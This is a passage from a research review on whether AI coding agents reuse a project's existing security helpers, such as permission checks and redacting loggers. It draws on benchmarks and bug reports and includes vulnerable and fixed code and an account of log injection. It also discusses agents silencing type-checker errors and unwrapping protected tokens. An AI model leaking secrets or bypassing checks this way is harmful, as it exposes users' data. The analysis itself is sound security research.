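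The agents read between 16 and 26 times as much code as the standard limit in the retrieval experiments, yet the relevant safeguard appeared in the output of their tools in only 27% to 36% of runs. Compared with the best retrieval method for the same model, the agents' pass rate on the functional tests was 2.7 to 7.1 points higher, while their secure rate differed by at most 1.3 points in either direction.

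Their searches help explain this. About 71% of the queries named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. The 9% figure slightly undercounts security searches, because an agent can look for a permission check using a function name that contains no security word. Counting such searches by their intent raises the share only to 13%.

The agents didn't use the safeguard in 41% of the runs where they saw it. The shares of runs in the table are estimates based on the three agents' rates.

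| What happened in the run | Approximate share of runs | Secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw the safeguard and used it | 18% | 34.5% |
| The agent saw the safeguard but didn't use it | 13% | 15.8% |
| The agent never saw the safeguard | 69% | 12.7% |

Runs in which the agent saw the safeguard but didn't use it did only about three points better than runs in which it never saw the safeguard. Searches failed so often that about half of all secure results came from runs in which the agent never saw the safeguard. Some of those runs were presumably on level 1 tasks, where a careful programmer can write the check from general knowledge.

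This part of the study is observational, so agents may have found the safeguard more often in tidy projects or on tasks that were easier to secure anyway. In a statistical model that allows for such differences, the odds of a secure result were still 2.4 times higher when the agent had seen the safeguard. In 81% of the runs where the agent saw it, it did so before first editing the gap, so agents didn't usually come across the safeguard while checking finished work. The removal experiments also make a causal effect plausible, because the researchers changed only the context. But those experiments can't show that an agent that found every safeguard would reach 34.5%.

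### A permission check in OpenEMR

The OpenEMR task, where any logged-in user could amend a patient's record, illustrates how these failures arise. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the missing permission check with a severity of 8.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2022-2732*, 2022).

The right permission, `amendment`, appeared at the time only on the patient overview page, which uses it to decide whether to display a panel. The code closer to the gap was less helpful. A check further down the same file used a different permission, `trans`, and only controlled how the form looked. The two pages for listing and printing amendments had no check.

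With only the target file, none of the 18 attempts was secure. Contexts chosen for functionality produced at most three secure attempts, mainly because they tended to include the unprotected sister pages. General security advice from outside the project produced one secure attempt. Some of the code written with this advice checked only that the user had logged in, so an attacker with an ordinary account would pass. Other attempts required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who needed the page. Neither check matches OpenEMR's rule, though both are sensible guesses for a program that handles medical records.

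A method that traced the form's data to the database found the overview page's permission check, and six attempts were secure. The reference context led to 12, and four more attempts called the right check too late. In simplified form, with `save_amendment` standing in for the database code, the difference looks like this:

```php
// Misused: the change is already in the database
if (isset($_POST['mode'])) { save_amendment(); }
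if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) { exit; }

// Secure: the check comes first
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) { exit; }
if (isset($_POST['mode'])) { save_amendment(); }
```

Both versions behave the same for a clinician who has the permission, so the functional tests pass. If an attacker lacks the permission, the first version still changes the patient's record before returning an error page.

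In the repaired page, *Add/Edit Amendments*, Bandaru and Miller put the check before any code that handles the form. They also distinguish users who may change amendments from those who may only add new ones. The overview page checks for the right to change amendments, so a model that copied that line unaltered to the top of the repaired file would lock out users who may only add them. Even a model that has found the correct safeguard therefore has to adapt it to the page where it will be used.

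Yu and colleagues picked this case because it was the access-control task on which the contexts differed most. It shows how a check can be missing, misleading or late, but 12 of its 18 attempts were secure, which is far above the average for access control.

### Other benchmarks and newer agents

Other researchers have found the same gap between working and secure code, though its size varies widely. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) removed code from 27 C and C++ projects to make 318 tasks. It checked the models' replacement code with the projects' own tests and with inputs known to crash the vulnerable versions. The best agent, OpenAI's o3 model in a system called OpenHands, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 53.5% of tasks. The best model without an agent system, GPT-5 with a few retrieved functions, did so in 39.3%.

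On average, an agent system raised the share of code that passed the functional tests by 18.3 points and the share that survived the crash input by 14.5 points. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents mainly improve correctness, but these averages are fairly close. The conclusion fits some combinations of model and agent system much better than others, such as GPT-5 in OpenHands, where the gains were 25.5 and 4.7 points.

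The most common flaw in the best agent's working but insecure code was a missing check, followed by an incorrect one. In one task from the spell checker hunspell, the agent didn't check that a position fell inside a word before reading the letter there, although it had access to the surrounding code that did the indexing. This looks a lot like the failures in CASE-BENCH. But Shen and colleagues didn't record whether each project had a helper for the missing check, so we can't tell from their results how often agents failed to use an existing one.

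About 30% of the working code from the best agent in SecRepoBench was insecure, compared with 75% of Claude Code's in CASE-BENCH. The kind of flaw can't fully explain this difference. SecRepoBench relies on crashes in C and C++, where generic checks often help, but models also did poorly on the memory-safety tasks in CASE-BENCH. The choice of tasks clearly affects these rates a great deal, and neither is a general rate for code written by agents.

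Newer models have since overtaken those used by the agents in these two studies. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 450 tasks. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of their solutions worked, but even the best model produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1% of tasks. Zhao (2025) found a similar gap in an earlier set of Python tasks, where the agent that produced the most working code solved 57% of tasks correctly and 11.8% securely.

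Newer models still depend heavily on the surrounding code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91.0% of attempts when similar code elsewhere in a C or C++ repository had the needed check, and in 42.0% when that code lacked it.

### How far the results apply to a redacting logger

Yu and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that they could rebuild and attack, and balanced the set across flaw types and projects. Every task involves code where the original developers made a security mistake, so the exploitable rates would probably be much lower for ordinary programming requests. Six projects supply 67 of the 145 tasks, although the ranking of the contexts stayed much the same without those projects.

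The study could also miss small differences. Its main comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5.6 points, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The reference context's overall gain is well above 5.6 points. The losses from removing the policy and the caller contract are below it and come from only three models, so their exact sizes and order could easily change if the study were repeated.

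The small gaps are less of a concern than they first appear. Yu and colleagues didn't test requests for whole features, which leave the agent more choices than a ten-line hole does. Wu and colleagues built tasks of different sizes from the same vulnerabilities, asking agents to fill in functions, write whole files or rebuild large parts of a project. On larger tasks, the code worked less often but was secure at least as often. They suggest that a hole in existing code makes a model more likely to recreate the old vulnerable version. If so, CASE-BENCH's format may slightly exaggerate the problem.

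The type of protection is a bigger obstacle to applying any of these rates to the shop, because none of the studies reports separate results for redacting loggers or secret types. The closest category is Wu and colleagues' *information exposure*, where the model must decide which data to withhold. They tested six models on eight such vulnerabilities, each at three task sizes. Only one of the 144 attempts was both working and secure, compared with 34.3% for memory safety. Eight vulnerabilities are very few, and Wu and colleagues don't record whether the projects had a helper that would have hidden the data. But the shop's request has the same difficulty, because "log failed payments with enough detail to debug" doesn't specify that the customer's email address should be left out.

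## What is known about redaction in logs and error messages?

Researchers have tested whether models can recognize and repair code that leaks data into logs, and have compared logging code written by agents and by people. None of these studies varied whether a repository had a redacting logger or a secret type and then measured how often new code used it. The closest evidence comes from SecLogging, a set of 101 real logging defects that Yuan and colleagues collected. Given only the defective code, models correctly identified missing masking in about one case in ten.

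### The defects in SecLogging

Yuan and colleagues searched public issue trackers and found 949 reports about logging in 93 projects. They kept the 101 reports, from 63 projects, that clearly concerned security and had a known solution. Two of the researchers sorted these into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improper redaction or masking | 43 | A database system logs a query before redacting it |
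| Sensitive information exposure | 38 | A login component writes a user's cookie to the log |
| Insecure log storage or settings | 13 | A default log format lets attackers forge entries |
| Leaks through errors and exceptions | 7 | An exception message contains a row of user data |

In 36 of the 43 masking cases, the code had no mask where it needed one, and in the other seven the mask failed. Yuan and colleagues don't explain why masking cases are the largest category. This may be because someone has to remember to add the mask at every logging call, and a call without one works normally.

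The ranking also depends on how the researchers separated the top two categories, because a password in a log is both exposed and unmasked. The percentages in their detection results imply 40 masking cases and 39 exposure cases. The set contains only leaks that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how common each kind is in working code.

### Recognizing a missing mask

Yuan and colleagues gave the defective code to eight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-nano. Each model had to decide whether the code contained a security problem, choose one of the four categories and one of ten narrower patterns, and propose a repair. In some runs the model also received an explanation of the security pattern, the description from the original issue report, or both.

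This table averages the eight models' results. The first column of percentages is for choosing the right category, and the other three are for choosing the right pattern.

| Input | All defects | Missing masking | Leaked credentials | Leaked private user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 33.5% | 10.1% | 58.1% | 13.6% |
| Code and explanation | 35.3% | 11.1% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Code and description | 37.4% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 10.2% |
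| Code and both | 35.2% | 9.7% | 42.5% | 18.2% |

The difference between whole categories is just as large. Given only the code, models chose the right category for 68.0% of exposure cases and 10.6% of masking cases. Cases where a mask exists but fails were harder still. Across all models and inputs, only four of 224 attempts at these cases had the right pattern.

These rates probably understate how often the models notice missing masks, because a model that noticed a leaked password but labeled it "exposure" got no credit if the researchers had classified the case as masking. A program that labeled every defect as exposure would score 38.6% (39/101), which beats the average model. GPT-4.1-nano came close to doing that, scoring 87.2% on exposure and 10.0% on masking. The scores cover only defective code, so they don't measure how often a model would flag a safe log line.

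If the gap between credentials and private user data isn't just another effect of labeling, a model reviewing the shop's code would be much more likely to notice a leaked card token than a leaked email address.

Adding the issue description raised the average by 3.9 percentage points. (Yuan and colleagues give a smaller gain in their discussion, from 36.5% to 37.4%, but the starting figure doesn't match their detailed results.) DeepSeek-V3 improved from 41.6% to 52.5%, while Qwen3-32B got slightly worse. These gains are small given that the description is a person's account of the actual problem, which a model writing new code wouldn't have.

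The pattern explanation helped less, and it made models considerably worse at identifying leaked credentials. In *Defects4Log* (2025), a benchmark of 164 real logging defects of all kinds, however, detection improved by 10.9% when models received knowledge such as detailed scenarios of defect patterns. The two benchmarks differ in both their defects and the added text, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

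All eight models are also old by now, and several are small. Newer ones may do much better.

### Repairing the leaks

Yuan and colleagues scored repairs by how closely they resembled the developers' own. Their *patch similarity* averages two measures, one comparing the texts character by character and the other comparing which words they share. With only the code, average similarity was 44.1%. It fell to 39.7% with the explanation, 39.5% with the description and 36.5% with both.

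A repair can differ from the developers' and still work, so two of the researchers also read the repairs from the runs with the highest and lowest similarity. DeepSeek-V3, given only the code, proposed repairs for all 101 defects, and the researchers judged 84 effective. DeepSeek-R1-32b, given the code and the description, proposed repairs for 36, and they judged 27 effective.

DeepSeek-V3's result supports the suspicion about labels. In the same setting, it identified missing masking in only two of 36 cases, but only 17 of its 101 repairs were ineffective. Even if all 17 were missing-mask cases, it would still have repaired 19 of the 36, so it could evidently fix many leaks that it had miscategorized.

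A repair counts as effective whether the model writes a new mask or calls an existing helper, so we can't tell how many of the 84 successes reused the project's own code.

In one case, the right repair also depended on the project's policy. A Python class printed a customer's name, address, age and national identification number, and the developers masked all of them. The model masked the name, street and all but the last four digits of the identification number, but left the city and age readable. Its repair had a similarity of 92.8%. Yuan and colleagues describe showing the partial number as common industry practice. It may well be, but the model could not determine whether this project allowed it.

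### The Flink repair

Another repair was in a project that already had a suitable helper. The method `stringifyOption`, which formats settings for error messages, printed passwords in full. Yuan and colleagues don't name the bug report, but the details match one filed with Apache Flink, a stream-processing system. A user had forgotten a required setting for a database table, and the error message listed the settings they had supplied, including the password.

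Apache Flink's *Class GlobalConfiguration* documents a check for sensitive settings and a placeholder to print in their place. A feature request to the project shows that both existed by version 1.8.1, when they hid any setting with "password" or "secret" in its name from a web page. The leak was reported later, in version 1.13.0.

The developers' repair uses both, as in this simplified version:

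```java
static String stringifyOption(String key, String value) {
    // The repair adds the next two lines
    if (GlobalConfiguration.isSensitive(key))
        value = GlobalConfiguration.HIDDEN_CONTENT;
    return String.format("'%s'='%s'", escape(key), escape(value));
}
```

The model used neither. It restructured the code around a set of configuration options, including a new one for the password, but didn't fix the line that printed the value. The similarity was 22.3%.

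The helper probably wasn't in the model's input. Yuan and colleagues list the defective code, the explanation and the issue description as inputs, with no other files from the repository. If the bug report is the right one, the description wouldn't have helped either, because its author suggested a mask inspired by a different project, Kafka. Flink's code is public, so `isSensitive` may have been in the model's training data, but that was evidently not enough. The case is an example of missing context, and it can't show what the model would have done if its input had included the check.

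A human contributor, deadwind4, also started with a new mechanism. They proposed adding an `isSecret` flag to Flink's configuration options and didn't mention the existing check. Unlike the model's repair, this change would have hidden the password. But it would also have changed Flink's public interface, although a two-line fix was enough.

### Developers bypass their own redactors

In several of the real defects, the project had a redactor but the developers left a path around it. For example, Apache Hive, which runs queries over large datasets, added a redactor in *Add hook interface so queries can be redacted* to clean queries before copying them to other machines in a job file. The internal plan for each query still contained the original text, and *Hive query plan returns sensitive data to external applications* describes other programs fetching that text and logging it.

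Yuan and colleagues describe the same bug a little differently, as a call to Hive's performance logger that ran before the redactor. In both accounts, the redactor worked on the text it received, but the leaked copy never went through it.

Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs, masked sensitive settings, but the function that warned about unrecognized settings printed their original values. If an administrator misspelled the name of a password setting, Kafka did not recognize it and wrote the password to the log.

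The shop's logger has a similar weakness. `RULES` masks a field called `email`, so this call would print the full address even though it uses the right logger:

```python
log_event("payment_failed", id=p.id, customer=p.email,
          reason=err.code)
```

The person or model writing the call needs information about the field names as well as the function. A model given only `log_event`'s signature, which accepts any field, has no basis for choosing `email` over `customer`.

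Apache Spark, another data-processing system, had a setting for which parts of a query to redact, but a bug report shows one of its servers logging a query with the database password in it anyway. Saruta fixed this with a one-line change, after which the same kind of log entry showed a mask in place of the password.

In another Flink report, *The debug log will print the sensitive information*, a user called dengxaing said that a debug log printed passwords used for communication between Flink's components. Pohl (2026) replied that `GlobalConfiguration` already had logic for hiding such values, though he thought it would need generalizing first.

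These cases are a poor baseline for comparing people with models, since each is on record because somebody made a mistake. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how many of the 36 missing-mask cases were in projects with a helper that would have supplied the mask. But the cases do show that overlooking an existing redactor is an ordinary human error, even for people who know the project far better than a model with a few files in its context.

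### How agents write log lines

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in 81 open-source repositories. In 58.4% of the repositories that could be analyzed, agents' pull requests changed logging less often than people's. Where both groups did change logging, agents typically changed about 30% more log lines per 1,000 lines of code. Most of that difference came from the agents' smaller pull requests. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups were nearly identical.

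In 58.4% of repositories, agents and people placed a similar share of their log lines in error-handling blocks, which is where the shop's failed-payment log would go. This could mean that agents pick up a project's habits, but logging inside error handlers is also common everywhere. The similar placement doesn't show that agents and people log the same data.

The method can't settle that, because the researchers counted log lines by searching for standard calls such as `logger.error` and `console.log`. In the shop, this search would find the plain call and the hand-written mask but neither of the two calls to `log_event`. If an agent replaced a plain call with the redacting logger, the search would count the change as a deleted log line. Ouatiti and colleagues acknowledge that they may miss a project's own wrappers. They checked the search on 380 changes and found that it caught 94% of log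 lines, but it could easily catch far fewer in a project that requires its own logger.

They also looked for written instructions about logging, and found them in only 61 of the 1,308 agent pull requests with any visible instructions. In 15 of those 61, the instruction came from the issue the agent was working on, and agents complied in five of the 15. The paper's headline figure, that agents fail to comply 67% of the time, apparently comes from these 15 cases. Eight of the 15 issues asked for changes to how the code logs, which is the type of request closest to "use our logger", and agents complied with three of the eight.

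In another 36, the repository's instruction file had a rule about adding logs, and agents followed it in three. Some of those agents may not have loaded the file, and some of the tasks may not have needed a log line. The dataset also dates from the time of models such as GPT-4o, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

Reviewers commented on logging in about 2.2% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them, and in about 6% of those that changed logging. A plain logger call in the shop could therefore pass review without comment, although a reviewer might still fix it. Where a pull request introduced logging changes, later commits revised the logging in 77.2% of cases for agents and 81.6% for people. Ouatiti and colleagues didn't record whether any of these revisions added or removed a mask.

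### Unescaped input in logs

Logs are also vulnerable to *log injection*, in which an attacker submits text containing a line break and the program writes it to the log unchanged. The text after the break then looks like a separate, genuine entry.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 119 short tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Each task asks for one function and doesn't mention security. The researchers ran the code against a functional test and an attack. Among OpenAI's main models, the overall share of attempts that worked but were vulnerable to the attack fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

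Log injection was an exception. Nearly all the working code remained vulnerable in every model family, including the newest models. The Python samples put the user's message straight into the log entry without removing line breaks. Removing them takes a single call, so the models can presumably do it, but they don't do so unprompted.

The evidence for this result is limited. The benchmark tests for some weaknesses with only one or two tasks, and the models received a single unfinished function with no surrounding repository. The result shows what the models do by default when there is no helper to call.

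In the shop, `log_event` also happens to protect against this attack. It prints the fields as a Python dictionary, and Python writes a line break inside a dictionary's string as the two characters `\n`. The plain call and the hand-written mask insert the text directly, so both could produce a forged entry if the shop accepted an email address with a line break in its domain. This protection is easy to lose in a reimplementation because the programmer who wrote `log_event` and the model that copied its masking may not have thought about it.

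### An experiment that would measure reuse

The payment service could be one task in a direct test. Researchers would prepare four versions of its repository: one with both `log_event` and `Secret`, one with only `log_event`, one with only `Secret`, and one with neither. In the version with only `log_event`, the token is a plain string, so `RULES` would need a rule for `token`, or even a correct call to `log_event` would print it.

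For each version, some attempts would put the safeguards directly in the model's context, and others would leave an agent to find them. When the researchers leave a safeguard out of the context, they could replace it with irrelevant code of the same length, as Yu and colleagues did in CASE-BENCH. They should also vary whether the payment file already imports `log_event`, because an import line may matter a great deal. In the Python tasks on reading YAML, a format for settings files, Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models mostly used an unsafe loader that the prompt had imported.

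A model asked to log failed payments could write only the payment's number and the error code with the standard logger. That would be safe and perhaps sensible, but it wouldn't test whether the model reuses the repository's redaction helpers, because the log would contain nothing to redact. A request for a log that lets support staff identify the customer would give the model a reason to include the email address, without mentioning privacy.

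To score an attempt, the researchers would trigger a declined payment with a distinctive fake token and address, then search for both values in everything the program writes, including error messages. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) describes a similar check for log injection that searches the code's log output for a planted line break or forged entry.

The researchers would then change `mask_email` to hide the domain and run the same code again. If the logged address changes, the new code depends on the project's helper, even if it reaches the helper through another function. RepoReuse would miss such indirect use. In the repository with both safeguards, the tests would distinguish all four answers:

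| Answer | Passes functional test | Hides full address | Hides token | Follows the changed mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logger call | yes | no | yes | no |
| Masking written by hand | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Project's logger | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Project's logger, unwrapped token | yes | yes | no | yes |

None of these studies measures how often agents unwrap protected values or silence a type checker, so testing secret types requires a further task. The researchers could ask an agent to log the last four characters of the card token, which would give it a legitimate reason to call `reveal()`. They would then count how often the full token reaches the log and how often new code declares the token as `str`.

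They should also count comments that tell the type checker to ignore an error, and record what each one does. If an agent passes `p.token.reveal()` to the stricter `log_failure` and silences the error, the token ends up in the log. If it passes the wrapped token to `mask_email` and silences that error, the program crashes without leaking anything when it tries to split the address.

The researchers would need dozens of small services with different helpers, because detecting a difference between 50% and 60% reuse with 80% probability takes about 390 independent attempts per condition, and repeated attempts at a single task aren't independent. The services should preferably be new ones that no model has seen in training. Programmers who are new to the code should attempt the same tasks, since the first proposed fix for Flink's password leak came from a person and didn't use the existing check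 either.

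## Why would a model write the common idiom when the helper is in view?

A model that has `log_event` in its context may still write `logging.error`, for at least four possible reasons. Training may have made the standard logger so likely that the model still writes it after seeing the project's logger once. The model may copy an old function nearby that uses the standard logger. It may not treat `log_event` as a safeguard, because the name doesn't mention redaction. Or training may have rewarded the model for passing tests, which give the same result whichever logger the code calls.

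These explanations can all be true at once, but each predicts that a different change would help.

| Explanation | Change that should increase reuse |
|---|---|
| Training habit | More calls to `log_event` in the context |
| Copying nearby code | Fewer old calls to `logging.error` in the context |
| Unrecognized safeguard | A more descriptive name, such as `log_redacted` |
| Training on tests | Training that also rewards calls to existing helpers |

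### When the context contradicts training

A *context-memory conflict* arises when text in the context contradicts what a model learned in training. Most research on these conflicts uses factual questions, but Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, created them in code. They had three small Llama 3 models solve short Python problems and noted which functions and operators each solution used. Then they gave each model the same problem with a false statement about one of those functions or operators.

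According to some statements, Python had removed the function or operator. According to others, a new function with identical behavior had replaced it. For example, if a model's solution used `sorted`, the replacement would be `new_sorted`. An answer followed the context if it avoided the old function or operator and used the replacement if there was one.

| Statement in the context | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
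|---|---|---|---|
| Python removed the function | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| A new function replaced it | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Python removed the operator | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that followed the context, and the column headings give each model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The replacement statement is closest to the shop's situation. Given that statement, the 8B model used only the old function in 52% of its answers, only the new one in 26%, both in 14% and neither in 8%.

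Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on what they learned in training. Their results on factual questions fit this conclusion: the 8B model almost never accepted a false capital city, while the 1B model accepted one about half the time. On code, however, the larger models followed the context more often. Extending either trend to current models, which are far larger than 8B, would be risky.

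They also tried to steer the models by changing their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They measured how activations typically differ between prompts with and without a conflict, then added or subtracted an adjustment based on that difference while the model wrote. On the code problems, this made the 8B model follow the context in 6% to 11% of the cases where it previously hadn't. Steering it back toward its training worked in 20% to 26% of cases, though that test had few answers. Steering is therefore possible but weak, and a company using a commercial model usually can't access its activations.

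A model is arguably right to ignore a claim that Python has removed `sorted`, because the claim is false. The shop's request is different because `log_event` exists and doesn't contradict what the model learned about `logging.error`. That should make the project's logger easier to reuse, but the standard logger still works, so the model has less reason to switch.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) examines a more realistic conflict, in which a library's API (the functions it offers to other code) has changed since the model was trained. Models were considerably more likely to adopt the new version when given documentation of the change, but they still sometimes left out the updated function or kept using the old one. Prompting them to reflect on their answers helped.

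### The effect depends on the task

A model's training does not always override the text in its context, even when the model has strong prior knowledge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested six models on passages that agreed or disagreed with the models' prior knowledge, and varied the task. Disagreement made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. When the task was to answer a question using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its prior knowledge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower when the contradiction was implausible than when the passage agreed with its prior knowledge.

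Context could also override a model's own knowledge when it shouldn't. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time with a passage that agreed, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. A project's logger is a plausible thing to find in a repository, so these results give some reason to expect a model to use it.

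The experiments use factual questions, and it isn't obvious which of the tasks most resembles logging a failed payment. The model can almost copy the line if the function just above the gap calls `log_event` with nearly the same fields. If the context contains only the logger's definition, the model has to compose the call itself, and its training may have more influence.

### How a strong habit can survive one look at the helper

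A model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so we can compare two ways of continuing the code by their odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before seeing any of the shop's code, a model is 200 times as likely to write the standard logger as the project's `log_event`. Suppose also that each call to `log_event` in the context multiplies the odds of `log_event` over the standard logger by 20.

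| Calls to `log_event` in the context | Odds of standard logger to project's logger | Chance of project's logger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 to 40 | 98% |

One call to `log_event` in view greatly raises the odds that the model uses it, but the model still writes the standard logger about ten times out of eleven. If the tool always takes the most likely continuation, the model never uses `log_event` with one call in view and always uses it with two. If the competing idiom were weaker, with starting odds of only 2 to 1 against the helper, a single call would raise the chance of reuse to 91%.

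Old code that calls the standard logger can undo the gain from calls to the helper. Suppose each plain `logging.error` call in the context multiplies the odds of the standard logger by five. If the context already has two calls to `log_event`, adding one plain call brings the odds to 2.5 to 1 in favor of the standard logger and lowers the chance of reuse from 67% to 29%.

Repetition can have a strong effect on real models, though they don't apply a fixed factor to each example. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave models a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. When the statement appeared twice, every model in the Pythia family gave the false answer in 85% to 97% of cases. Four or eight copies added little.

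They also found some evidence that the habit is stronger where training examples are common. Of the 31 models they tested, 17 were more likely to answer with the memorized capital for countries that people write about often. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such pattern. If the pattern holds for code, models should be unusually likely to keep using the standard logger, since few lines of code are more common.

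The wording around the question mattered at least as much. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital when the prompt asked an ordinary question, but did so 95% of the time when completing a sentence that began "Of course". Whether a model follows memory or context therefore isn't fixed, and a small change to the shop's request could alter which logger it writes.

### Helpers that no model saw in training

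Private libraries provide a more direct test, because a model can't have learned their functions and a researcher can put the documentation into the context. Early work focused on finding the right functions. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) used one program to retrieve useful functions from the documentation and a model to write code with them. Later researchers asked whether a model would use the functions once it had them.

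Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To See is Not to Master* with two public libraries too new for the models to have learned. One, ndonnx, works with arrays of numbers, and the other, numba-cuda, runs Python code on graphics chips. Four models attempted each task first without documentation and then with a description of every function it required, so retrieval couldn't fail.

The descriptions raised the share of numba-cuda tasks solved at the first attempt by 5 to 9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, improved from 35.9% to 44.2%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize how small these gains are, but the gains on ndonnx were larger, at 11 to 21 points. Even on ndonnx, the models failed many tasks despite having all the information they needed.

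Some failed solutions never called a required function, and others called it incorrectly. In one task, a model had to convert its input with `asarray` before multiplying it. Both functions were in the context, along with the requirement that at least one input to the multiplication be the library's own type of array, but the model skipped the conversion and the code crashed. In another task, it passed only one argument to a function that needs three. Only the skipped calls resemble a bypassed logger, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind.

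They also found that models solved some tasks by writing the logic themselves instead of using the library. This reimplementation counted as success because the tests passed.

These results suggest that a model may also skip a helper because it doesn't know how to use it. *Learning from Execution* (2026) argues that documentation alone leaves out how functions constrain one another and work together. Its system, MemCoder, runs the model's code and turns the results into usage guidelines for later tasks. The shop's logger has a rule of this kind, because it masks an email address only if the field is called `email`. But a model that has seen one complete call to `log_event` has most of what it needs to use the logger, so not knowing how probably explains less here than it does for an array library.

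Zhang and colleagues then trained models on synthetic code examples that used each library. Across both libraries and several models, this raised the share of tasks solved by 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points compared with giving no documentation. We would expect this improvement if habit were the cause, since training changed the models' default behavior. But the examples also taught the models how to call the functions correctly, so the result doesn't prove that habit was the cause.

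Varying the type of information a model gets about an API could help separate ignorance from habit as reasons for writing the common idiom. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) does this, using tasks built around gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

Ma and colleagues tried a similar change in RepoReuse, giving coding agents the complete source of functions the agents had written in earlier tasks, but it barely helped. They conclude that the agents had access to existing code and were not disposed to build on it. This fits the earlier finding that agents read nearly all of these functions and left many uncalled. It does not explain why the agents lacked that disposition. Habit in the narrow sense explains only part of it, because many of the skipped functions, such as `center_within_groups`, had no one-line public equivalent.

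### Copying nearby code

The best experimental evidence concerns imitation. Yu and colleagues used the 74 CASE-BENCH tasks whose repositories contained an example of insecure code. They inserted one such example at a random position in a context that already contained the right safeguards. The share of correct but exploitable code rose by 6.3 percentage points.

To check whether the extra text had merely distracted the models, the researchers replaced the exemplar with irrelevant code of the same length in the same place. This raised the share by only 0.6 points. In 666 attempts, with three models and three attempts per task, the exemplar added roughly 42 exploitable results and the irrelevant code added roughly four. The exemplar also added 4.8 points in a more ordinary context, chosen by the best retrieval method for functionality.

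An insecure exemplar is usually a working example of a similar feature, so it can also help a model that would otherwise have written broken code. Some of the increase may therefore come from attempts that were never close to secure and went from incorrect to correct but exploitable, rather than from models abandoning the safeguard.

The agents' behavior also supports this explanation. On tasks where the repository contained an insecure example, agents came across one in 43% to 51% of runs, more often than they found the relevant safeguard. When they saw an insecure example, 61.6% of their results were correct but exploitable, compared with 48.4% when they didn't. This comparison is observational, and agents that read more of the surrounding code may also write more code that works.

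Imitation can also help security, as it did when GPT-5.4 copied a check from elsewhere in libjpeg-turbo. In the shop's code, though, an old refund function with a plain `logging.error` call could lead the model to write the same call even when `log_event` is also in the context. The model would be even more likely to copy that line than most exemplars in CASE-BENCH, because it would only need to change a few words.

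### Recognizing a safeguard by its name

Yu and colleagues also gave safeguards neutral names throughout the repository while leaving their code unchanged. This lowered the secure rate by 3.1 points overall, 4.6 on web tasks and 1.2 on memory-safety tasks. They suggest that models partly recognize safeguards by names such as `check_permission`.

The two kinds of task plausibly differ because a memory check often compares a position with a length, which makes its purpose visible in the code. A permission check may only pass two words to another part of the program, so its purpose is hard to tell without a descriptive name.

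Names help a model understand what any function is for, so the experiment doesn't show that models are especially sensitive to security words. The losses are also small, with the overall figure only just above the three points that Yu and colleagues treat as practically relevant. Both this edit and the exemplar experiment were exploratory, so the exact sizes are estimates.

Many companies give internal code opaque names, such as a product's initials or an abandoned project's code name. A logger called `kx_emit` would give a model little reason to choose it over the standard one, especially if the context contains a call to it but not its definition. The shop's name for its logger, `log_event`, is only slightly better. It describes an ordinary logging function, and in a refund feature, a model might treat it as a tool for counting refunds.

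Renaming it `log_redacted` would make its purpose clear at every call. The experiment only removed information from names, so it didn't measure how much adding information would help, but the change is easy to try. The new name could also mislead a model into passing it an unwrapped token, as if the function masked anything it received, which is the mistake in the shop's fourth answer.

### Tests that do not register a bypassed helper

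Coding models are often trained on tasks where they receive a reward if their code passes the tests. The reward is the same whether the code calls a helper or repeats its logic. If writing familiar code is slightly easier for the model than working out how an unfamiliar function behaves, this training could strengthen the habit of writing code from scratch.

The evaluation part of this explanation has good support. In RepoReuse, duplicated logic built up over a chain of tasks while pass rates barely changed, and Ma and colleagues argue that benchmarks based on pass rates can't detect the problem. A developer who compares models only on such benchmarks would have no reason to prefer the one that reuses more code.

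The claim about training is a conjecture. Ma and colleagues tested finished models, and none of the studies here compares versions of a model trained with and without a reward for reuse. Such a comparison would also need tasks where using the helper doesn't affect whether the tests pass, as with `log_event`. When a helper contains difficult logic, rewarding test results could even encourage reuse.

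Some skipped calls must have another cause. When the model in Zhang and colleagues' study left out `asarray`, the code crashed, so any reasonable test would have caught the omission.

### Which explanations have experimental support

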